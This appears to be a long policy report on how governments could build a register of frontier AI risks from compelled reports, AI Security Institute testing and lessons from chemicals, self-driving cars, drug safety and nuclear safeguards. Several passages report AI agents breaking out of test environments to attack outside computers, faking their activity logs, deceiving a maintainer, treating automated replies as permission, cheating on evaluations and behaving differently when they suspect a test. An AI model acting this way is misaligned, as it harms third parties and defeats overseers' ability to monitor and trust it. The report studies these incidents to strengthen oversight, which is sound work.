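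Both comparisons may be right, since Astra could behave better than Sol in ordinary work and worse when stuck on a hard hacking problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. A register compiled from OpenAI's headline claim would have recorded an improvement and missed the exception, which matters more for loss of control.

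The size of the danger is less certain. OpenAI's card reports 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%, but AISI later reported 29.2%. It is unclear why the figures differ; they may cover different runs or count an attack at different stages. When AISI stated explicitly that the internet was off limits, attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs, which suggests that clear instructions prevent most attacks but not all. Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were, the test would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

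Astra often asked for permission before it acted, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. Asking protects people only if a person reads the request and can refuse it, which an official might overlook when recording it as a safeguard.

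### What the developer still controls

AISI chose the tasks and scored the results in all these tests, but it needed the developers to supply the closed models and let it switch off their classifiers. A company that disliked AISI's findings could give it less access next time. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a model on the EU market.

After the July incident, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. That is a reasonable response to agents attacking strangers, and AISI has tightened its own controls too. But OpenAI's review means that a company helps decide how severe a test of its own model can be, and some restrictions would hide what officials need to know. If AISI had run the July challenge without internet access, it would not have discovered that its agents would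 try to deceive a real maintainer.

The version of a model that a government tests can also differ from the one people use. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and that the public version had stricter safeguards. This difference doesn't undermine a test of what the model can do with its safeguards off, but it means the result can't go in the register's safeguards field. AISI also published its findings late, when the public had already been able to use GPT-6.2 Astra for two weeks.

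Short tests can also be inconclusive. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. It could use the model intensively and read its reasoning on only two of those days. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples showed that Astra suspected a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way. AISI works under similar constraints when it tests before a release, and OpenAI warns in its card that AISI's tests of Astra's alignment covered only "a small band of undesired behaviors".

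Government tests can also overstate a model's ability if it cheats, or understate it if testers allow too little computing power. Every model that AISI checked for cheating had tried to cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. AISI has also found that models solve harder tasks with more computing power, and it described its Zero Energy results as the least these models could do. Officials should therefore record how much computing power a model had and whether anyone checked the runs for cheating.

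Even an accurate score measures only part of a risk. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's December 2025 announcement of AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, stressed that the report described what models could do in controlled tests and did not assess real-world risks. Officials compiling a register would have to make that assessment themselves.

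### The investigation that OpenAI allowed

The best independent account of the attack on Hugging Face came from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation that studies AI risks. They could investigate because OpenAI gave them access. Their findings, including the faked activity logs, went well beyond what California's law would have required OpenAI to report.

OpenAI restricted the investigation in two ways. It limited the researchers to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May, Mission Local reports. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's relevant safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

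The report could therefore help officials describe what the agents did, but not explain why the company failed to stop them, which would leave most of the register's safeguards field empty. Officials would have good reason to lower their confidence in OpenAI's monitoring if its staff had seen warnings in May and carried on, but not if the signs were trivial. The investigation's terms made it impossible to tell which was true.

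OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons, since it faced possible lawsuits and had security weaknesses to keep confidential. The researchers may also have judged that a narrow investigation was better than none, and the public learned a great deal from it. But a register compiler should treat the report as independent evidence about the agents, but not about OpenAI's conduct.

AISI intends to have METR review its July incident. The two were still working out the scope when AISI announced the review. AISI would set a good precedent by letting METR examine AISI's mistakes as well as the models' behaviour.

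### New York's centre and the promise of embedded evaluators

New York is building its own capacity to test AI models. In November, Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital and will also independently evaluate the safety, security and operation of advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers.

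That combination could be valuable, because a team that has tested a model would be better able to judge whether a framework's thresholds make sense, and could suggest questions for DIGIT to put to every developer. The RAISE Act requires companies to register, publish and report, but it doesn't require them to give the centre a model, so access to unreleased models will apparently depend on agreements like AISI's. The centre's findings will also be less convincing if its donors have a stake in the companies it tests. On developers' internal use of their models, the state will still depend on the developers' own summaries.

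Embedded evaluators might reduce that dependence. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match this. Both promises are voluntary, and it is unclear whether any evaluator has started work under them.

Someone who works inside a company for months could learn things that a visiting team can't. They might hear about a model that nobody has offered to AISI, notice that a bad test result is missing from a report, or see how staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm. But an evaluator who needs the company's approval before telling a government anything would be in much the same position as METR and Redwood. The promises would help a register most if the evaluators could report directly to officials and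 the company could not dismiss them for doing so.

### Which fields can testing fill?

The table compares what a government can find out by testing with what the developer would still have to tell it.

| Register field | What government testing can supply | What the developer still has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and pathway | New routes to harm that appear during tests | Dangerous behaviour during training and internal use |
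| Models concerned | Public models, open-weight models and any others the developer offers | Models it has not released or offered for testing |
| Capability level | Results on one scale for several companies, usually as a minimum | Results from longer testing and from hazards the government did not cover |
| Likelihood | How often a model misbehaves or succeeds under test conditions | Attempts at misuse that it sees on customers' accounts |
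| Severity | Some evidence of how far an attack could spread | Harm it knows its models have caused |
| Safeguards | Whether testers could defeat the protections they were allowed to attack | Which protections apply inside the company, and what has changed since the test |
| Evidence and confidence | Results that don't depend on the developer's account | Which version the government tested, and how it differs from the one in use |
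| Date of last review | The date of the test | Notice that a stronger model exists or is on its way |

Testing is most useful for finding out what a model can do. It can also correct a developer's account of its safeguards if the developer lets testers attack them. It is much less useful for estimating the likelihood and severity of risks.

Unreleased models and internal use are the hardest to cover without the developer's help. AISI can't ask to test a model that it doesn't know exists, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not released. Even after a thorough test, officials would not know how many copies of a model the company was running, what those copies had permission to change, or whether a person checked their work. A government needs either a report from the company or someone inside it to learn those facts.

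## How have other industries' registers fared when built on company reports?

Regulators of chemicals, self-driving cars, medicines and nuclear material also depend on reports from those they oversee, and in each field gaps in those reports later came to light. Chemical companies filed poor data, a self-driving car company omitted the worst part of a crash, doctors failed to report most drug reactions, and Iraq concealed a uranium enrichment programme.

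### Chemical dossiers with missing data

Under the EU's chemicals law, REACH, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The company submits a dossier on the substance's properties and hazards, and must supply more data for larger quantities. Each dossier has entries for "endpoints", the effects that tests measure, such as toxicity to fish or harm to unborn children.

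ECHA first checks only whether a company's dossier contains every required element. Article 20 of REACH, as reproduced by REACH Online, normally gives the agency three weeks for this "completeness check" and bars it from assessing the quality or adequacy of the data at this stage. A dossier can therefore pass even if the company has left out a worrying result.

At first, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checked only that the relevant fields in a company's dossier were filled in. Its Board of Appeal ruled that the information also had to be meaningful and address the legal requirements, so ECHA began screening some dossiers manually and re-examined some it had already accepted. An office that receives quarterly summaries from AI developers could easily make the same mistake by recording only that each summary arrived.

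A later "compliance check" examines the data itself. REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020. German authorities also screened dossiers themselves. *REACH Compliance*, a study for Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), examined substances made or imported in the largest quantities. *REACH Compliance* (2020), from the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), covered those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. The Food Packaging Forum summarises ECHA's own checks for 2017.

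| Source of the figure | What the assessors examined | Share with deficiencies |
|---|---|---|
| BMUV | 1,814 dossiers on high-tonnage substances | 58% of dossiers |
| Umweltbundesamt | Individual entries for substances of 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 24% of entries, averaged across endpoints |
| ECHA, 2017 | 222 dossiers, mostly on substances of potential concern | 68% of dossiers |

These figures differ partly because the 68% counts dossiers and the 24% counts entries, and a dossier fails if any of its entries fails. If each entry had an independent 24% chance of being deficient, a dossier with three entries would have a 56% chance (1 − 0.76³) of at least one deficiency. ECHA also chose most of the dossiers behind its 68% because the substances were worrying, so that figure doesn't describe all dossiers. The 24% is a minimum, because the assessors found an average of 31% of entries too complex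 to judge.

Two faults were common in the high-tonnage dossiers. Some companies had tested a material that did not match the substance they registered, much as Google relied on an older model's safety results when it updated Deep Think. Some studies also did not follow the appropriate test guidelines. Officials would struggle to find the second fault in an AI developer's report, because there are few agreed guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities.

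ECHA could usually get the missing data once it asked. Slides published by BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute, show that 1,235 of the 1,442 evaluations ECHA had concluded (86%) ended with compliant information. Ofcom had a similar experience with Snap. But improvement has been slow. ECHA's latest report on REACH still lists data availability, data quality and late updates as problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). The EU's Transition Pathways website notes that the same report found that dossiers had improved, but many substances were still awaiting full evaluation roughly two decades after REACH came into force.

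A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer files to read than a chemicals regulator, but it couldn't wait as long, because test results for an AI model go out of date much sooner. A chemical is the same substance in every laboratory, so a sound test from 2010 is still useful and another laboratory can repeat it.

The German figures exist because a second set of officials could examine dossiers that ECHA had already accepted. California restricts developers' internal-use summaries to Cal OES staff with a need to know, so a similar outside screening would be very difficult there.

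### What Cruise left out of its crash reports

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which required named companies to report specified crashes involving automated vehicles. Under the 2023 rules set out in NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a company had to report a crash within one calendar day of learning of it and send an update on the tenth day. If it later received important new information, it had to report that the following month. California, by contrast, lets AI developers choose whether to amend an incident report.

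On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet because its sensors had not detected that she was underneath.

Neither Cruise's one-day report nor its ten-day report mentioned the dragging, which the company first described in a report to NHTSA on 3 November. Yet on 3 October, before filing the first report, Cruise had given NHTSA a video of the whole incident. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, adds that Cruise employees had tried to show officials the video that morning, but the part with the dragging failed to play.

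People could catch the omission by comparing the written report with the video. AI incident reports would be easier to check in the same way if developers had to attach the agents' original activity logs.

The incomplete reports still had some value. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October after receiving two reports of pedestrian crashes under the order and finding two public reports of Cruise cars moving too close to people in crosswalks. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars the next month. By then California had revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver, according to Chapman's *NHTSA* (2024).

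Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In the criminal case, it admitted providing a false record, intending to influence the investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. It also reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four of them, all of which involved low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

NHTSA asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form, so Cruise could not easily argue that the dragging was outside what it had to report. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to give only a short and plain statement describing the incident. A developer that described how its agents escaped but not what they did next might claim to have described the incident, although the state could still accuse it of making a misleading statement.

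For at least two years, Cruise also had to send NHTSA regular reports on four subjects:

- how many vehicles it operated and how many miles they travelled in each postcode area;
- important changes to the driving software;
- traffic violations, including those for which nobody issued a ticket;
- the benchmarks it used to decide whether its operations were safe enough to expand.

The mileage figures are especially useful because a list of crashes doesn't show the crash rate. Ten crashes in 100,000 miles is a hundred times the rate of ten crashes in 10 million miles. Counts of AI escapes should include the number of test runs for the same reason. The traffic violations are closer to the near misses that SB 53 mostly leaves out. However, NHTSA obtained these reports through a settlement with Cruise, so they don't cover other companies.

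The comparison with AI is weakest on detecting incidents. A crash on a city street leaves an injured person, damaged vehicles and often witnesses, all outside the company's control. An agent's escape from a sandbox may leave evidence only in the developer's logs, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked part of their logs.

### Drug reactions that doctors did not report

American drug companies must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious and unexpected reactions to their medicines within 15 days of learning of them. Doctors and patients can send reports to the company or the FDA, but federal law generally doesn't require them to. FDA staff then look for reactions that appear unusually often with a particular drug.

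Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to regulators. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review in *Drug Safety* covered 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, with the middle half of the results between 82% and 98%. If a regulator has 60 reports of a reaction, the median rate implies about 1,000 cases, but the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 330 to 3,000. A drug with fewer reports may therefore be more dangerous than one with more.

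A legal duty to report doesn't necessarily solve this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting of adverse vaccine reactions is mandatory. Doctors must suspect a medicine before reporting it, and they have little reason to when the harm is common anyway. The painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks, but a doctor whose older patient had one could easily blame age or smoking. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial revealed the danger.

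In 2007 Congress told the FDA to look for harm in health records as well as waiting for reports. The law set a target of access to data on 100 million people by 2012. The resulting system, Sentinel, works in several steps:

1. The FDA chooses a drug, a possible harm and a group of patients for comparison.
2. It sends the same computer program to insurers and health organisations.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own records.
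4. The organisations return summary results, so the full medical records stay with them.

Sentinel can correct for over-reporting as well as under-reporting. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors may have been more likely to report bleeding because the drug was new. The FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the older treatment, and found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran. A larger FDA study of Medicare patients in 2014 did find more bleeding in the digestive tract with dabigatran, along with fewer strokes and deaths.

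A regulator could use this method by ordering AI developers to run the same query on their logs. For example, each developer could count how often an agent contacted a computer outside its permitted list, though the counts would be only as accurate as the logs.

Sentinel's main advantage is that its data come from insurers and hospitals, which don't make the drugs and keep their records for treatment and billing. This would be harder to copy for AI, because developers hold the logs of their own models. The FDA can also detect small changes in risk because millions of people may take a drug under thousands of doctors, whereas an unreleased model may have only one company watching it. The method would suit frequent misuse of public models, such as fraud, much better than risks from unreleased ones.

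### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

Under the standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors verify it. The inspectors examine records, measure the material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. They also check that the quantities add up:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

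Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and they must decide whether measurement error explains it. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as the approximate amount that might be enough to make a bomb.

This calculation tests whether the declaration is correct, but it can't establish on its own that the declaration is complete. A secret plant with its own uranium supply would not appear in the calculation.

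Iraq exploited that difference. IAEA inspectors had regularly verified the material it declared at its Tuwaitha nuclear centre. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered that Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, near buildings the inspectors had visited.

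Iraq's first declaration after the war still omitted its enrichment programme. Foreign intelligence and a defector helped the inspectors decide where to look. In June 1991 they found trucks removing enrichment equipment from a military site, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots as the inspectors tried to photograph the convoy. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

The IAEA already had the legal right and duty to ensure that safeguards covered all of a state's nuclear material, including any it had not declared. But routine inspections concentrated on agreed points at declared sites, so inspectors had few practical ways to search for anything else.

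Checking what a state has declared can sometimes reveal an omission. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. Inspectors asked to visit two undeclared sites that might hold waste from the separation, and North Korea refused. The inspectors had strong evidence that the declaration was incomplete but couldn't establish how much plutonium it left out.

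The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, relevant research, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can take environmental samples, which may contain traces of secret work even after the equipment is gone. The IAEA also compares declarations with satellite images, trade data and intelligence from other governments.

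The IAEA words its findings according to how much access it has in a state. For a state with only the standard safeguards agreement, it normally concludes that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA may conclude, after a wider assessment, that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. An AI register could likewise distinguish "the company described its reported incidents accurately" from "officials searched for unreported incidents and found none".

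Computing power is probably the nearest AI equivalent to a stock of nuclear material. An inspector could add up the chip-hours available to a developer and subtract those used for declared training, testing and serving customers. A large remainder might point to an undeclared model. But the developer would supply many of the figures. The calculation also would not show what the model could do, or detect the theft of its weights, because a thief can copy the file without removing the original.

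Physical sites help nuclear inspectors too. Enrichment plants are hard to move and can leave traces for years, while a company can delete a model or run it in a rented data centre abroad. But governments can pass laws compelling companies in their own territory to admit inspectors, whereas the IAEA needs a state's consent to the Additional Protocol. This power would be less useful to Britain than to the United States, since OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in California.

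### What the California Report took from earlier industries

Bommasani and colleagues finished their report for Governor Newsom in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. They based several conclusions on existing incident-reporting systems. They advise governments to start with a narrow list of harms, because broad criteria have sometimes buried important reports, and to revise the list as evidence arrives. SB 53 starts with a narrow list but doesn't let Cal OES widen it.

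They also recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. They think reporting works better when companies and regulators both want to prevent the harm, or when the law gives some protection to those who report. In American aviation, for example, staff can send confidential safety reports to NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator. An AI developer might similarly be more willing to report a near miss to a body that can't fine it.

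Under New York City's law on hiring software, employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. Bommasani and colleagues warn of "null compliance", in which outsiders can't tell whether a company is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. Wright and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, examined 391 employers and found published bias audits from only 18. Training compute gives AI laws a clearer boundary, but developers still judge for themselves whether an incident meets SB 53's definition.

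In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues also discuss a 1988 computer worm that reached between 5% and 10% of all machines on the internet within a day, after researchers had spent years warning about weak security. They argue from this case that governments should act on early evidence, before insecure designs become too widespread to change. They cite pesticides, building codes and seat belts as evidence that firm safety rules can coexist with a successful industry. Pesticide regulation is the closest of these examples to maintaining a register, because American regulators re-evaluate pesticides as the science changes.

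Tobacco and energy provide the report's strongest evidence against relying on companies alone. Tobacco companies publicly emphasised doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company called such projections uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments need independent verification as well as disclosure.

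They don't claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. They also acknowledge that a government can regulate a building or a car within its borders more easily than software, and that people can't opt out of AI's effects on society the way they can opt out of smoking.

Independent verification is also harder for AI because researchers usually need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model. Doctors in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer by studying patients, and university scientists produced climate projections that agreed with ExxonMobil's, all without needing the companies' permission.

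## Which parts of a register could compelled reports fill?

An office that started a frontier AI register in December 2026 could begin with a hazard familiar from that year's incidents, in which an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers without permission from either its operator or that organisation. Attacks that criminals order from a model would need a separate entry, because they depend on how many criminals try and how many requests the developer's filters stop.

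The table works through the eight fields of the entry.

| Field | What the entry could record | What officials need to fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and pathway | An agent leaves its test environment, finds a weakness in another organisation's computers and breaks in to complete its task | Reports alone |
| Models concerned | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, at least one of them unreleased | Reports, once checked |
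| Capability level | The strongest models can take over a hardened simulated network that nobody is defending | Reports, once checked |
| Likelihood | The rate of break-ins per million agent runs, and the number to expect next year | Independent evidence |
| Severity | So far, mostly access to data and the cost of repair; potentially, a hospital without computers | Independent evidence |
| Safeguards | Sandboxes, limits on internet access, monitoring of agents, and how often each has failed | Reports, once checked |
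| Evidence and confidence | Who produced each finding, and how sure the assessors are | Independent evidence |
| Date of last review | December 2026; again after another attack or when a stronger model appears | Reports alone |

Reports alone are enough to fill in the pathway, because one honest account shows that this kind of attack can happen, and a company has little reason to invent an attack by its own agents. The account needs some detail, however. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Reports are also enough for the review date, because officials can reopen the entry whenever a developer notifies them of an incident or a new model. A mistaken notice would waste a few days' work.

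Officials should check the list of models because a company may be slow to add its own. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. A register compiled from published reports before then would have left Gemini out. Officials can check capability by having someone repeat the developer's tests on a common scale, and check safeguards by having someone attack them.

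Likelihood is harder to estimate because developers can count only the attacks they have noticed. They can supply the number of agent runs, but the count of attacks has to come partly from victims and security agencies. Britain already has some of this evidence. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Criminals probably started many of those attacks, so officials would have to separate them from the ones that agents started by themselves.

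With two separate lists, officials can estimate how many attacks are on neither. Suppose developers report 12 attacks and victims report 10, and 4 attacks are on both lists. Developers found 4 of the victims' 10, or 40%. If they found 40% of all attacks, the total is 12 / 0.4, or 30. The two lists together contain 18, so about 12 attacks remain unknown. The method assumes that attacks victims miss are no harder for developers to notice than attacks victims report. This is doubtful when an agent is good at hiding, and if the missed attacks are harder to notice, the true number would be higher than 30.

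The owner of the breached computers can usually judge severity best, since it can find out what the intruder read or damaged. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. During that month, the portal's owner may not have known about the breach. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data. Incident reports cannot establish the worst plausible case, so officials would have to work it out with hospitals, banks and utilities.

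Officials fill in the evidence field themselves, but they can't record high confidence if every source originates with the developer. One outside source, such as the victim's investigation, would improve the entry more than a second report from the same company.

### Why a year without reports proves little

Suppose that next year Cal OES receives no reports of attacks like these. Officials might conclude that the danger has passed. Whether they should depends on how many reports they would have received if it hadn't:

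expected reports = N × d × q × r

N is the number of incidents, d is the share that developers detect, q is the share of detected incidents that meet the legal threshold, and r is the share of those that developers report. With invented values of N = 20, d = 0.7, q = 0.1 and r = 0.9, developers detect 14 incidents, of which 1.4 meet the threshold, and they report 1.26. The state learns of only about one incident in sixteen, even though developers detect most incidents and report most of those that meet the threshold.

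Each attack has a 6.3% chance of producing a report (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9). If 20 attacks happened every year, the chance that none produced a report in a given year would be 0.937^20, or 27%, so the state could expect a year without reports more than once every four years.

A year without reports would be some evidence that there had been few attacks, but a poor basis for telling hospitals that they can relax. Five attacks would produce no reports 72% of the time. If officials began by thinking that 5 attacks and 20 attacks were equally likely, a year without reports would raise the probability that there were only five from 50% to 73%.

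The threshold is the main reason that a year without reports is weak evidence of few attacks. If q were 0.8 instead of 0.1, the expected number of reports would be about 10, and the chance of receiving none after 20 attacks would be less than one in a million. A year without reports would then be strong evidence that there had been far fewer than 20 attacks. The value of q may be even lower than 0.1, since Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition that the three states share. If q is zero, the state will receive no reports however many attacks there are.

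The formula also helps sort proposals for reform. A wider definition raises q, a duty to search old logs raises d, and penalties and whistleblower protection raise r.

Two of the assumptions are generous. The calculation treats incidents as independent, but a company with poor monitoring could miss all of its own incidents, which would make years without reports more common. It also applies the same detection rate to every incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked some of their logs, so the most worrying attacks may be the ones developers are least likely to detect.

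### What random checks can find

Checks would help with a different problem, the accuracy of the reports that do arrive. Suppose one report in ten contains a serious error and officials check n reports at random. The chance that they find no error is 0.9^n, which is just under 10% for n = 22. So 22 independent checks have about a 90% chance of finding at least one error.

If the estimate of 1.26 incident reports a year is roughly right, California won't receive 22. But officials could apply the same method to the quarterly summaries of internal use. If ten developers each sent four a year, there would be 40 summaries. If four of those contained errors, checking 22 chosen at random would find at least one of the four about 97% of the time, because officials would be examining more than half of the total.

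These figures assume that a checker always recognises an error. A checker who recognises only half of the errors would need 45 checks to reach the same 90%. One who reads a summary but can't see the original logs might recognise far fewer, so access to the logs matters more than the number of checks.

Random checks can also discourage careless reporting, since companies don't know which reports officials will choose. But these checks can't find incidents that nobody reported, because officials sample only from the reports they have.

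To find unreported incidents, officials would have to sample the AI agents' activity. If one run in 10,000 contained an unreported attack, they would need to examine about 23,000 random runs to have a 90% chance of finding one. That is far too many for people to read, but software could screen them. OpenAI's monitor has already screened more than twice that many coding tasks. A government would also need legal access to the logs and a way to tell whether they were complete.

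### Britain would receive nothing by right

Even good reports help only the governments that receive them. At the start of December 2026, Britain had no law requiring frontier AI developers to disclose the risks of their models or report incidents. A British register would depend on what companies volunteer, what AISI finds and what other governments agree to share.

Ministers have moved towards a law. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). The Financial Times published *UK ministers explore compulsory AI safety reporting* (2026) the same day. The government also asked AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to study how to respond to incidents involving agents. It does not appear to have introduced a bill since. The Prime Minister called at the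 end of November for developers to be "quick to report incidents", as 10 Downing Street put it, but he had no means of making them do so.

Backbenchers have also proposed AI legislation. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several private members' bills on the subject. Such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

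### How Washington lost its reporting requirement

The US federal government did once require reports. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about:

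- the training itself, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was only 10^23 operations. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not adopted that rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

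The order would have helped fill the register's fields for models, capabilities and safeguards. It also covered planned training, so officials could have learned of a model before it existed. It did not require incident reports. Its history also shows the risk of basing a register on an executive order, since a new president can quickly end the reporting.

No federal law has replaced it. Bipartisan bills in Congress would require incident reports, audits and evaluations before release, but none had passed by late November, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary, as are the incident-handling practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published in October.

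Those practices define this hazard much better than the state laws do. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" is one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. It counts whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. An action that an attacker directs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, does not count as the primary cause. The agencies also define near misses and provide channels for reporting them.

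A broad voluntary scheme could produce more reports than a narrow compulsory one. If there are again 20 incidents and a detection rate of 0.7, but 80% of detected incidents fit the definition and only 30% of those reach the government, the expected number of reports is 20 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 3.36, compared with 1.26 under the narrow law. However, companies would choose which 30% to report, and they may well leave out the incidents that embarrass them most.

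For now, a few states have stronger rights to information than the federal government. Tam notes that Connecticut has joined them to a limited extent, with a law on internal risk-reporting channels and whistleblower protection. The federal government could ask the states to share their reports, but state laws give it no general right to those reports.

### Developers that may escape every law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British law could still impose conditions on companies that sell their models in Britain, as EU law does for companies that sell in the EU. It would have little power over a company that only publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. An American state would likewise struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer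 with no office or customers there.

Some foreign developers may not meet the thresholds. A model that uses 40 billion parameters on each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations to train, by the rule of thumb for training compute. That is below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and less than a tenth of the American threshold, though the Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk if it proved unusually capable.

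More models will fall below the thresholds as training methods improve. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, developers could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train with one that took 10^25 after about seven months to a little over two years. A reporting law would gradually stop covering dangerous models unless its threshold were repeatedly lowered.

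Modified open-weight models are the largest gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training a downloaded model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The state laws count later rounds of training towards their threshold, but it is unclear whether someone who retrains another developer's model becomes a frontier developer.

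Compelled reports might miss incidents involving modified open models. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on a drive that anyone can buy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. If a hobbyist's modified agent attacked a hospital, the original developer might have no logs of the attack and the hobbyist would be unlikely to report it, so officials would have to learn of it from the hospital.

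### The case for relying mainly on reports

Mulani and Whittlestone made the most detailed argument for reports in 2023, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. They wanted developers to send the British government "training run reports" before, during and after training a new model, ideally starting a month before training began. The reports would give a full account of the tests the company had run, the compute it had used, and the type, number and location of its chips.

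They argue that access to a finished model can't replace such reports, for three reasons. The government may lack the staff or expertise to run some of the tests developers run. Using the model can't reveal some facts, such as how much compute a company used. Nobody can test a model that hasn't finished training, so a government that waits for access has less time to prepare. The third reason is the strongest, since preparing a hospital or a bank for a new kind of attack can take months.

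This would also be cheap. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a team of one policy manager and two technical experts, although that was for a pilot with only a few companies. Their main worries were that reports might leak to competitors or criminals, and that companies might stop running tests that could reveal a danger. They suggested assuring companies that officials would use the information only for certain purposes, and perhaps offering companies some protection from liability.

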